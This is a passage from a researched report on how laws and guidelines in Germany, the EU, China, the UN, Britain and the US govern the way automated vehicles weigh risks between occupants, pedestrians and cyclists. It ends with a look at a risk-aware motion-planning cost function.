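Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, any duty to save the larger number, and the protection for uninvolved people. A decree of June 2022 restored a little of that last protection. If a vehicle can save its occupants only by endangering others, it may not rank the others' protection below the occupants'. Kirchmair reports that this is known as the "Mercedes rule", after the company representative who had promised to put occupants first. The decree covers only conflicts between occupants and everyone else, so it does not protect a pedestrian on the pavement when a car swerves towards her to spare two people on a crossing.

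Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, criticise the Act for not defining "personal characteristic". They doubt whether jaywalking is one, like age or ethnicity, so a developer can't tell whether the software may prefer to hit the jaywalker. They think it plausible that the Act follows the Constitutional Court and forbids offsetting numbers of victims, but they want a clear statement. They want public authorities to provide it, because they believe companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide questions that have no unambiguous ethical answer.

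### May the software count?

Kirchmair argues from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights that the law should probably let the software protect the larger group, and perhaps require it to. Besides forbidding the state to kill, the article obliges it to take precautions against known dangers to life, which is why countries need rules such as blood alcohol limits. In a true dilemma, people die under every policy, and the state must answer for their deaths. The larger group dies if the state bans comparing numbers, and the smaller group dies if the state requires it. Choosing at random kills more people over time than comparing numbers does, and if the law is silent, manufacturers decide.

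Kirchmair thinks the objection based on the hijacked aircraft fails, because shooting down an airliner kills its passengers for certain, while a car's software compares probabilities of harm. In the Finogenov case, the European Court of Human Rights found that using gas to end the siege of a Moscow theatre put the hostages at grave risk but did not in itself violate their right to life, since they had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas a car's swerve is not meant to save the person it swerves towards. Kirchmair therefore concludes only that Article 2 arguably neither prohibits nor requires counting lives. In Germany, most legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on doing so.

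Kirchmair's other main argument resembles the Ethics Commission's. All road users share a common danger, so people who did not know which group they would be in would choose to protect the larger one. Whether this argument works depends on how likely each person is to be in each group. In an invented example, there are ten emergencies a year in which a vehicle will hit five people unless it turns towards one other person. If it never turns, it hits 50 people a year, and if it always turns, it hits ten. Someone equally likely to be in any of the six positions therefore cuts their risk by 80% by agreeing that the vehicle should always turn.

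But suppose the five are usually bus passengers and the sixth is usually someone walking alone. Turning then raises yearly deaths among lone walkers from zero to ten, and a person who always walks has no selfish reason to agree to it. The Ethics Commission's own condition was that risk should fall equally for every road user. Because vehicles carry people in groups and pedestrians are often alone, a counting rule could easily breach that condition while reducing total deaths. The lives saved would have to justify the rule, and the law would still need a separate limit on the harm the rule may do to bystanders.

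### The European clauses

The European Commission used similar wording in Annex II of its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves. It doesn't cover cars whose driver has to be ready to take over. The small-series scheme also limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type in the Union each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* started to lift that cap in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, and it left the text of Annex II unchanged.

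Point 1.1.2(d), which gives human life the highest priority, applies to normal traffic. Taken literally, it would set λ, the risk accepted per second saved, at zero, and the vehicle would hardly ever drive, since standing still is nearly always safer. The European Commission cannot have meant that, because point 1.1.2(c) requires the same vehicle to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. It must therefore be lawful to accept some risk to save time, but the regulation does not state the rate. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), an earlier draft with comments from industry and national authorities in the margin, gave even less guidance. Its example was "giving all road users and vehicle occupants the highest priority", which does not rank any of them above the others.

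The other clauses come under a heading on critical traffic scenarios (emergency operation). Point 2.1.1 requires the vehicle to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. The two prohibitions beneath it were not in the 2021 draft. Point 2.1.1.1 forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" where an alternative risk to human life is unavoidable. Point 2.1.1.2 forbids the vehicle to prioritise protecting human life inside it over protecting human life outside. Point 2.1.2 adds that the avoidance strategy "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved.

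Their position in the annex matters. A planner might count its occupants' risk 1.5 times as heavily as a cyclist's when it chooses how close to drive to a cycle lane, with no emergency in sight. Point 1.1.2(d), the rule for normal traffic, sets no priority between their lives. A lawyer for the cyclist could answer that point 2.1.1.2 has no opening condition about emergencies and expresses a general principle. That reading is the better policy, but the layout of the annex favours the manufacturer. The European rule on occupants and outsiders is therefore weakest in routine driving, where these trade-offs occur most often.

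Point 2.1.1.2 also sets a minimum weight for outsiders but no maximum. Read this way, it requires that an outsider's life count for at least as much as an occupant's. A manufacturer may treat them equally, and nothing in the clause stops it from counting the outsider's life three times as much. The clause could also be read as a rule about outcomes. In Nyholm and Smids's case, a truck heads for a car with five passengers. Under equal weights, the car would swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly pedestrian, because five lives outweigh one. She would die so that the occupants could live, which could reasonably be called subordination. But the reading in terms of weights is more likely, because forbidding every such outcome would always put outsiders before occupants, and the European Commission could have written that in a few words.

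The table applies the clauses to some invented planners, all of them in an emergency that endangers life whichever way the vehicle goes.

| How the planner treats people | Allowed under Annex II? |
|---|---|
| An occupant counts 1.5, an outsider 1 | No (2.1.1.2) |
| An occupant counts 1, an outsider 3 | Yes, as far as 2.1.1.2 is concerned |
| A child counts 2, an adult 1 | No (2.1.1.1) |
| A cyclist gets a higher harm estimate for lack of bodywork | Yes (2.1.2) |
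| An old pedestrian gets a higher harm estimate because of age | Unclear |
| A speeding driver counts 0.4 | Unclear |
| Five people count as five | Probably |

An old pedestrian is a difficult case because age or disability can make a person more vulnerable. Suppose a vehicle must pass between a woman of 80 and a man of 30, and a collision would have a 20% chance of killing her and a 10% chance of killing him. A planner that values both lives equally and estimates harm accurately will steer closer to the man. A planner that ignores frailty but counts her life double would make the same choice. Point 2.1.2 seems to recommend estimating harm accurately, but point 2.1.1.1 seems to forbid the resulting choice.

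One way to reconcile them is to separate vulnerability that comes from how people travel from vulnerability that comes from personal characteristics. The European Commission's examples of vulnerable road users are pedestrians and cyclists, and the planner can take their means of travel into account without sorting people by who they are. Age and frailty are personal characteristics. The German Rule 9 expressly covered physical constitution, and in the regulation a "shall not" ought to prevail over a "should". On this reading, the planner must give the woman of 80 and the man of 30 the same harm estimate, even though it will be wrong for both.

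Wheelchair users are harder to classify, because the regulation lists them with cyclists and pedestrians as road users an ADS must detect, but a wheelchair also usually reveals a disability. For valet parking, manufacturers must also pay special attention to avoiding pedestrians, "in particular" children and prams. Neither provision need conflict with the ban on weighting, since slowing down near a child or giving a wheelchair user more room normally delays the vehicle by only seconds. The ban applies when protecting them would mean sacrificing someone else's life.

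The European text also leaves open whether a vehicle may take a driver's speeding into account when weighing lives. Speeding is conduct, which is not obviously a personal characteristic, so European law now has the same gap that Kriebitz and colleagues found in the German Act.

The number of people in danger is easier to take into account, because it isn't a characteristic of any person. Kirchmair finds no rule in the regulation on choosing between larger and smaller groups, and thinks the answer depends on whether minimising risks under point 2.1.1 includes steering towards the smaller group. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 had also declined to give a concrete answer for every dilemma and asked for public involvement. In practice, the lack of a rule favours counting, because a planner that adds up risk over everyone involved counts people automatically, and its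 developer would have to write extra code to prevent this. Such a vehicle could still meet resistance in Germany, since the regulation leaves member states free to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic.

### Weights inside a braking formula

The European Commission avoided numbers in Annex II, but Annex III contains several, some of which determine how people are weighed. The clearest example is the braking rate assumed in the cut-in formula described earlier. Assuming weaker braking raises the time-to-impact threshold, which excuses more collisions.

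The European Commission's 2021 draft assumed that vehicles with standing or unbelted occupants would brake at 2.4 m/s², whoever was in front. The final text keeps that assumption only where another vehicle cuts in, and otherwise assumes 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the thresholds are as follows.

| Who moves into the path | Occupants seated and belted | Standing or unbelted, 2021 draft | Standing or unbelted, final text |
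|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 1.41 s | 3.05 s | 3.05 s |
| A pedestrian or cyclist | 1.41 s | 3.05 s | 1.32 s |

The time of 1.32 seconds comes from the formula, although the regulation's table still shows only 3.05 and 1.41 seconds. This time is shorter than 1.41 seconds because the European Commission assumes that the brakes of a vehicle with standing passengers reach full force sooner.

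Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road 28 metres ahead of a shuttle doing 50 km/h, two seconds before impact. At 2.4 m/s² the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, and the formula in the draft would have excused it. At 6 m/s² it stops after about 18 metres. (A separate clause in the draft did protect pedestrians who crossed in plain view at up to 5 km/h, so the weak figure mattered mostly for runners and for cyclists who moved over.)

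The braking figure of 2.4 was weak because standing passengers fall when a bus brakes hard, and some of them get hurt. In the margin of the draft, UITP, the international association of public transport operators, objected that full braking was "definitely not feasible" for public transport and that human bus drivers do not brake like that today. The Dutch authorities drew a different lesson from their own trials, in which jaywalkers left shuttles very little time to respond. Navya, a French shuttle maker, asked where the figure came from, and CITA, an inspection body, asked for the reason behind it. The reply to CITA in the margin was "DE value for buses?"

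So a figure of uncertain origin determined how much danger a pedestrian would face to keep standing passengers from falling. To illustrate what the final version changed with invented numbers, suppose a full emergency stop gives each standing passenger a 0.5% chance of serious injury, while gentle braking gives the pedestrian a 30% chance. Hard braking then causes fewer expected injuries if fewer than 60 passengers are standing, and more if over 60 are. The final text assumes hard braking however many are standing. In this conflict, the European Commission chose to protect the most exposed person regardless of total harm. A manufacturer may depart from the final text's figure if it documents its assumptions and shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

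When a car cuts in, the preference is reversed and the standing passengers are spared, presumably because the car's occupants have a body shell, belts and airbags. This fits the advice in point 2.1.2 to consider vulnerability, but the treatment of motorcyclists does not, and looks like an oversight. The higher figure applies to "pedestrians or cyclists", and a motorcycle that cuts in is a vehicle, so as the rule is worded, its rider gets the 3.05 seconds meant for people inside cars.

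The European Commission sets a similar number for routine driving. When an automated vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, drivers with priority should not have to slow down, but in dense traffic the Commission lets the vehicle take a gap that forces them to. The Commission assumes that these drivers need 1.5 seconds to react and can be made to brake at up to 3 m/s², so the smallest permitted gap at 50 km/h is 3.8 seconds. If the assumed braking were 6 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 2.7 seconds, which would save the automated vehicle's occupants time by making oncoming drivers brake harder.

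The European Commission dropped the braking formula for valet parking in 2026. The vehicle, which is limited to 30 km/h, must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. This absolute duty effectively limits speed further. If a child could step out two metres ahead, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after the usual short delay can be sure of stopping in time only if it is travelling at about 13 km/h or less. The only drawback is a longer journey, which is easy to accept in a car park, where the car is often empty. On a main road, the same duty would slow traffic to near walking pace.

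### China and elsewhere

China has guidelines but, so far, no binding rule on choosing between lives. The Ministry of Science and Technology released them on 23 July 2025 through a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving*. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li Menghan, 2025) reports that they give priority to human life both inside and outside the vehicle, and call for systems to look for ways to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) explains that they cover driver assistance as well as automated driving, so they apply much more widely than the European clauses. Minimising harm to humans would ordinarily mean counting them, but the guidelines mention people inside and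 outside the vehicle in the same sentence without ranking them, so they don't settle conflicts between passenger and pedestrian.

China is quickly developing binding law on automated vehicles, but the provisions described here do not cover how to weigh lives. The country's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) describes requirements for safety management, testing and the handover to a human driver. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with nine articles on automated driving. One article would require manufacturers to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before selling a vehicle. Passing that test would not settle whether a vehicle should protect a passenger or a pedestrian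 when both are obeying the rules.

Chinese scholars disagree about whether a robotaxi operator's contract with its passenger puts the passenger's life ahead of a pedestrian's. The operator is a carrier, and under Articles 822 and 823 of the Civil Code a carrier must do its best to help a passenger whose life is at risk and must normally pay compensation if a passenger dies. Some writers infer that the passenger comes first. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, disagree. They argue that although the pedestrian has no contract with the operator, Article 1002 protects every person's life against harm by anyone. The operator's duty to passengers covers only what it may lawfully do, and it may not lawfully perform the contract by driving into a pedestrian. They say the operator is not negligent if the passenger dies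 when it could not save both.

This answers the carrier's argument better than an appeal to equal worth alone, because it explains why a real duty to the passenger does not permit driving into a pedestrian. It helps less with ordinary risk. A robotaxi that passes a cyclist with a metre to spare has not driven into anyone, and an operator could describe passing that closely as prompt service to the passenger.

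Chen and Liu also want humans to remain the final decision-makers, with software acting only after passengers and operators have exhausted every means of intervening. They imagine a father in the vehicle and his son in the road. The father would willingly die for the boy, but software that puts passengers first would kill the boy. However, a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in less than a second and a half. A passenger looking at a phone will not make a choice in that time, so the software's default setting will determine the outcome in almost every case, and humans have to make the decision when they write that setting.

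Others in China disagree about whether the law should contain a moral rule at all. Luo and Mei (2026) believe that extensive discussion can resolve disputes over what common standards for moral algorithms should contain. Li Dashan, in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, holds that a vehicle needs to follow traffic law and that utilitarian or other higher-order rules are neither necessary nor feasible. Traffic law settles many encounters, but when two lawful manoeuvres endanger different people, it does not determine which to choose, and the planner cannot avoid that choice.

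Explicit rules are rare elsewhere. In 2023, Kirchmair found none in the United States at federal or state level. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless vehicle to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash if its system fails, but has no rule for dilemmas. British law and the new UN rules rely mainly on a general standard of safe driving. In Japan, IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, a private proposal, advises the state not to recommend vehicles for putting their occupants' lives before those of uninvolved people. The proposal also includes the contrary argument, that people outside the vehicle have no claim to special treatment because they also benefit from automated transport, and calls for a national discussion.

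## What does the "competent and careful driver" standard require?

A law can require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, instead of regulating how it weighs people. The new UN rules and British law both do this. Courts and driving examiners already judge people by such a standard, and it can apply to any kind of software, including a neural network with no cost function to inspect. But someone still has to establish how a competent and careful driver treats a cyclist, and in a sudden emergency such a driver may not make a choice at all.

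### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards approved two sets of rules with a shared technical basis. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply. A GTR is a template that each country can choose whether to write into its own law, while a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

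Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object.

The main requirement in the draft GTR of early 2026 is that an ADS must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers. The draft also says that the system must follow traffic rules and that its driving "shall not cause collisions". According to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, the system must create no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Inside Global Tech's short outline of the main provisions mentions nothing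 like the European clauses on weighing occupants against outsiders, but it could have left such a rule out.

Even without explicit weights, the ban on causing collisions favours some people over others. In Nyholm and Smids's case of the truck and the elderly pedestrian, if the car brakes and the truck hits it, the truck caused the collision. If the car mounts the pavement and hits the pedestrian, the car arguably caused the collision, even though it saved its five passengers. A manufacturer that wants to comply therefore has a reason to make the car brake, which protects the pedestrian.

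How far this protection goes depends on how authorities decide what caused a crash. A proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during pre-approval road testing and, if the ADS played a part, to show how they had dealt with the cause. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the ban is absolute and so makes no allowance for blocked sensors, unpredictable people or the physical limits of braking.

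The drafters also discussed who counts as a road user. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

### A standard without a fixed measure

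The UN rules don't specify how to measure a competent and careful driver. Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the standard as a "general concept" and a comparator. Each manufacturer must explain how it applies the concept. It may compare its system with a model of a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or do both, and the draft does not rank one approach above the other. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

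Industry and consumer groups both dislike this vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the standard defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, calls the comparison with a human foundational but insufficient without objective criteria. But Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check manufacturers' safety claims before vehicles reach the road, while the Alliance opposes review before deployment and would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk". Unreasonable risk is no easier to measure, and the phrase gives an engineer less help than the human standard, because people have at least some shared idea of how a careful driver behaves.

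### Britain's three options

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In deciding this, the secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

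The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, describes three safety standards that the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had considered. These would require a vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

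Invented numbers show how far apart the options are. Suppose average drivers have ten injury crashes over some distance and careful drivers have six.

| Invented vehicle | Crashes | Its own fault | As safe as a careful driver | Causes no fault crash | Safer than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Y | 5 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z | 9 | 2 | No | No | Yes |

Vehicle X never causes a crash but is poor at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The fault-based standard would accept it, although its passengers and the people around it are more likely to be hurt than with Y. None of the three tests depends on who was hurt, so their results would be the same even if all five of Y's crashes had injured cyclists.

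The UK government prefers the "competent and careful driver" standard. It says such a driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for machines, which never tire. Manufacturers replied, correctly, that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, but the chosen standard has much the same problem.

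The UK government also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to prove that they meet such a target, and crash counts arrive too late to help with authorisation. The European Union, for example, has suggested a criterion of one death per ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets it, an operator would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand vehicles running ten hours a day about eight years.

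The UK government proposes to judge a vehicle's behaviour by how well it controls its movement, anticipates hazards, obeys the rules, interacts with others and adapts to conditions. The government reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. For RDW, a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

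The UK government expects that if each automated vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This doesn't quite follow, because software can drive well for weeks and then misread a person pushing a bicycle. An examiner can infer a lot from forty minutes with a human learner because people who drive well in one street usually recognise a pedestrian in the next.

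### What the draft principles add about people

Two of the ten draft principles directly address how risk is distributed. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety for all and try to keep risk low for people inside and outside the vehicle, without a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any one group. Under Principle 7, vehicles should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

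Principle 6 fills a gap in the other standards, but "disproportionate" is hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 car occupants and 100 cyclists are seriously injured in a city each year, and that automated vehicles change those numbers to 600 and 120. Total serious injuries fall by 35%, but cyclists' injuries rise by 20%. If "disproportionate" means large compared with the overall benefit, 20 extra injuries might be acceptable because 400 are avoided. If it means that one group is worse off while another benefits, the vehicles do not meet the principle.

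The consultation supports the stricter reading, because it says the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft principle is weaker, since a ban on disproportionate increases implies that some increases are allowed. Changing the wording to "avoiding any increase" would match the stated aim. Even then, the principle wouldn't require equal gains, so a fleet that cut occupants' injuries by 400 and cyclists' injuries by only five would comply.

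Principle 6 applies to emergencies and to ordinary driving, where the European ban on favouring occupants is weakest. Its main weakness is that an increase in cyclists' injuries takes years to show up across a fleet, but the transport secretary authorises a vehicle before the fleet exists. The principle will probably matter more in the yearly performance review that the Act requires than at authorisation, unless manufacturers have to estimate each group's risk in advance.

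Principle 7 also differs from the European rules on age and disability. In the earlier example of the 80-year-old woman and the 30-year-old man, the European text is unclear on whether the planner could take her frailty into account. The British draft lists older adults among the people who deserve extra consideration, so a vehicle that gives her more room complies with it. The draft doesn't specify whether the vehicle may put the man in serious danger to give her that room.

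In the example of the cyclist and the oncoming car, the British approach means the vehicle should wait, whatever value of λ its developer chose, and an examiner in the passenger seat could check that it does. Under Principle 1, vehicles should follow the Highway Code, which advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and to wait if they can't. This rules out the pass at 1.0 metre. Crossing the centre line into a short gap in oncoming traffic is not careful driving either.

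This works because road authorities have already settled what a careful driver should do there. But the Highway Code sets no comparable figure for how far a car in the middle lane should move away from a truck and towards a small car. Careful drivers differ on this, and an examiner would accept a range of positions. Within that range, the developer's cost function still determines who bears the risk.

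The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Under the Act, the principles guide the transport secretary's judgement, so even the final version would leave more discretion than the European ban on favouring occupants.

### The United States and the computer driver

The "competent and careful driver" standard fits American federal law badly, because the Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires safety standards in objective, measurable terms so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sought comments on the draft global technical regulation (GTR) in January 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt all or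 part of a GTR, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, which include safety cases, behavioural competencies and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions. None of the chapter titles refers to weighing one person's risk against another's.

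States and cities write the traffic laws, and states set their own conditions for road testing. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. This makes manufacturers answer for traffic offences, but much of what matters to a cyclist, such as a slightly smaller gap at a slightly higher speed, is not an offence.

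Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, propose to fill the gap with negligence law. A "computer driver" would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it did something that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would be responsible. A court would compare the vehicle's conduct with that of a reasonable driver in the same situation, and the injured person would not have to find the fault in the software.

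*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* considers legal and ethical issues as well as total harm in deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Suppose a fleet halves road deaths, but one of its vehicles drives through a red light in clear weather and kills a cyclist. A regulator who looks only at total harm would be satisfied. Under a duty of care, however, the manufacturer has wronged the cyclist and cannot use the lives saved elsewhere as a defence.

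The duty therefore protects each person individually, which a fleet average cannot do. But its reach is limited because a negligence claim requires an injury. If a fleet passes a million cyclists slightly too closely and hits one, the court will consider only that collision, and may be unable to tell whether a few more centimetres would have prevented it.

### The careful driver as a formula

Engineers can quantify the human standard by simulating a driver and comparing the ADS with it. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, includes such a model in its guidance. The model driver notices danger when a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

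If the automated vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car cuts in ahead at a steady 40 km/h, those speeds determine the distance the model driver needs.

| What the model driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Reaches full braking | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

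If the gap was 12 metres when the danger became visible, the model driver would have avoided the crash, so the ADS should avoid it too. At 9 metres, the model driver would have hit the other car, and the guidance treats the collision as one a careful driver could not have prevented.

The reaction time assumed for the model driver considerably affects which crashes are excusable. If the driver started braking after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75, it would need a gap of 8.6 metres, and a crash that began with a gap of 9 metres would no longer be excusable. Whoever sets the reaction time therefore decides how much of the danger other road users must accept as unavoidable.

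Waymo has published a more demanding model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time varies with the situation, since people respond sooner to an obvious threat than to one that develops gradually. In 2022 Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from in and around Chandler, Arizona, and put the model in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own system avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%.

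The comparison is useful because it sets a higher standard than the average driver, whose record includes drunk driving. Under draft British Principle 10, any human data used for comparison should likewise represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. But Waymo designed both the test and the system that passed it. The UN guidance allows manufacturers to do much the same, so an authority should ask how the result changes when the model driver reacts a little faster.

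Reference drivers measure how quickly someone responds, which is only part of careful driving. The one in Regulation No. 157 can only brake, so it does not cover choices between endangering one person and another. Few such choices arise where these lane-keeping systems may operate. According to the copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, they are allowed only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The most precise version of the human standard therefore applies to roads without pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most vulnerable in a collision.

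### When the careful driver has no time to think

In an emergency, the standard for human drivers gives the least guidance on how to weigh one person's safety against another's. In the New York case of *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked hard and leapt out of the moving cab, which ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that he had not been negligent, because the law does not require calm judgement from someone in sudden danger. American courts call this the sudden emergency doctrine, and it normally applies only if the driver did not create the emergency.

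The excuse exists because drivers have too little time to deliberate. At 50 km/h, the model driver of Regulation No. 157 covers 16 metres before starting to brake. A person who hits someone in those circumstances has mostly reacted, rather than decided whose life mattered more. Kirchmair and the German Ethics Commission point out that this excuse doesn't settle how to program a vehicle in advance, when developers have months to choose the weights.

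This leaves two ways to read the standard in a dilemma, and neither gives much guidance. The standard could require an ADS to do at least as well as a startled human. Almost any competent system would pass, including one that always protected its occupants, as long as it hit fewer people overall. The standard could instead require the choice a careful driver would make with time to think. Crash records can't show what that choice is, because drivers in emergencies don't have that time, and the surveys described earlier show that people disagree when they do have it.

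Under guidelines proposed by the Japanese research body IATSS, a manufacturer that equips a vehicle with an algorithm meeting certain conditions should escape criminal punishment when the vehicle harms someone, as should the others involved. But IATSS insists that this conclusion must rest on criminal law theory, not on soft law such as the guidelines themselves. The law must either justify the programmed choice as lawful or excuse the people who made it. Justification seems the better basis, because an excuse suits someone who could not have done otherwise.

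Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues try to supply the missing guidance with what they call exceptional driving principles. They argue that traffic law and the duty of care already describe what road users owe one another, and that an automated vehicle should respect both in normal driving. When another road user breaches their duty and creates a danger, the vehicle may depart from the traffic code to avoid a crash, for example by crossing a solid line into an empty lane. It may not avoid the crash by breaching its duty to a third person.

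Under the principles, the car in the case of the truck and the elderly pedestrian should brake and may steer into any clear space, but it must not mount the pavement and hit her, even to save five passengers. No one has to set a weight for her life or count the people in the car. The UN ban on causing collisions has a similar result, but the principles also give a reason for it, which is that she has done nothing to lose the protection the car owes her.

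The principles work less well if nobody has breached a duty. A tyre may burst on a well-maintained car, or a small child may run into the road. If the car can't stop and every path leads to someone who has done nothing wrong, it owes each of them the same duty.

A more common difficulty is deciding how much risk is reasonable. Suppose that swerving into the next lane would save the occupants from a 30% chance of death but give a motorcyclist behind them a one in 10,000 chance of being hit. Most people would accept that swerve, but most would reject it if the motorcyclist's chance were one in three. The duty of care forbids unreasonable risk, so the swerve becomes a breach somewhere between those figures. A human driver never has to specify that threshold, but a planner that compares trajectories by their risk needs a numerical value for it.

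## Can fairness between road users be written into a cost function?

A planner needs a limit on the risk it may impose and a rule for sharing out the risk that remains. Geisslinger and colleagues published formulas for both in 2022. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, took weights from a survey and broke down the results by type of road user. The formulas and results are detailed enough to check how each fairness rule affects different road users.

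### From a predicted position to a risk

The planner first predicts where each nearby road user will be over the next two seconds. A neural network called Wale-Net takes up to two seconds of the road user's past positions, the movements of surrounding road users and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the road user's position as a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the most likely point.

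The collision probability is roughly the share of that bell curve inside the space the automated vehicle will occupy. The planner uses three curves, for the other vehicle's front, middle and rear, to account for its length. This method accounts only for prediction errors, because the planner treats a cyclist's present position as known exactly.

The planner then estimates the harm to each person on the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier:

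H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury of at least grade 3 ("serious") on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, Δv is the change in the person's speed, and the other letters are fitted coefficients. The coefficients differ between people with a vehicle body around them and people without one. For vehicle occupants, the harm also depends on where the vehicle is hit. In the US crash data, impacts on the driver's side appeared more harmful than impacts on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger set the harm equal for both sides.

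The planner calculates a risk for each moment of the trajectory and keeps only the highest value. Squeezing past a cyclist quickly therefore scores the same as driving alongside one for a long time, if the peak risk is the same. Geisslinger accepts this as an approximation, because collision probabilities at successive moments depend on one another in a way that cannot be determined from the network.

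Estimating risk takes most of the extra computing time, adding 1.3 milliseconds per trajectory to the 1.1 milliseconds that conventional planning takes. The fairness calculation accounts for about 0.1% of the added work.

### A cap that can backfire

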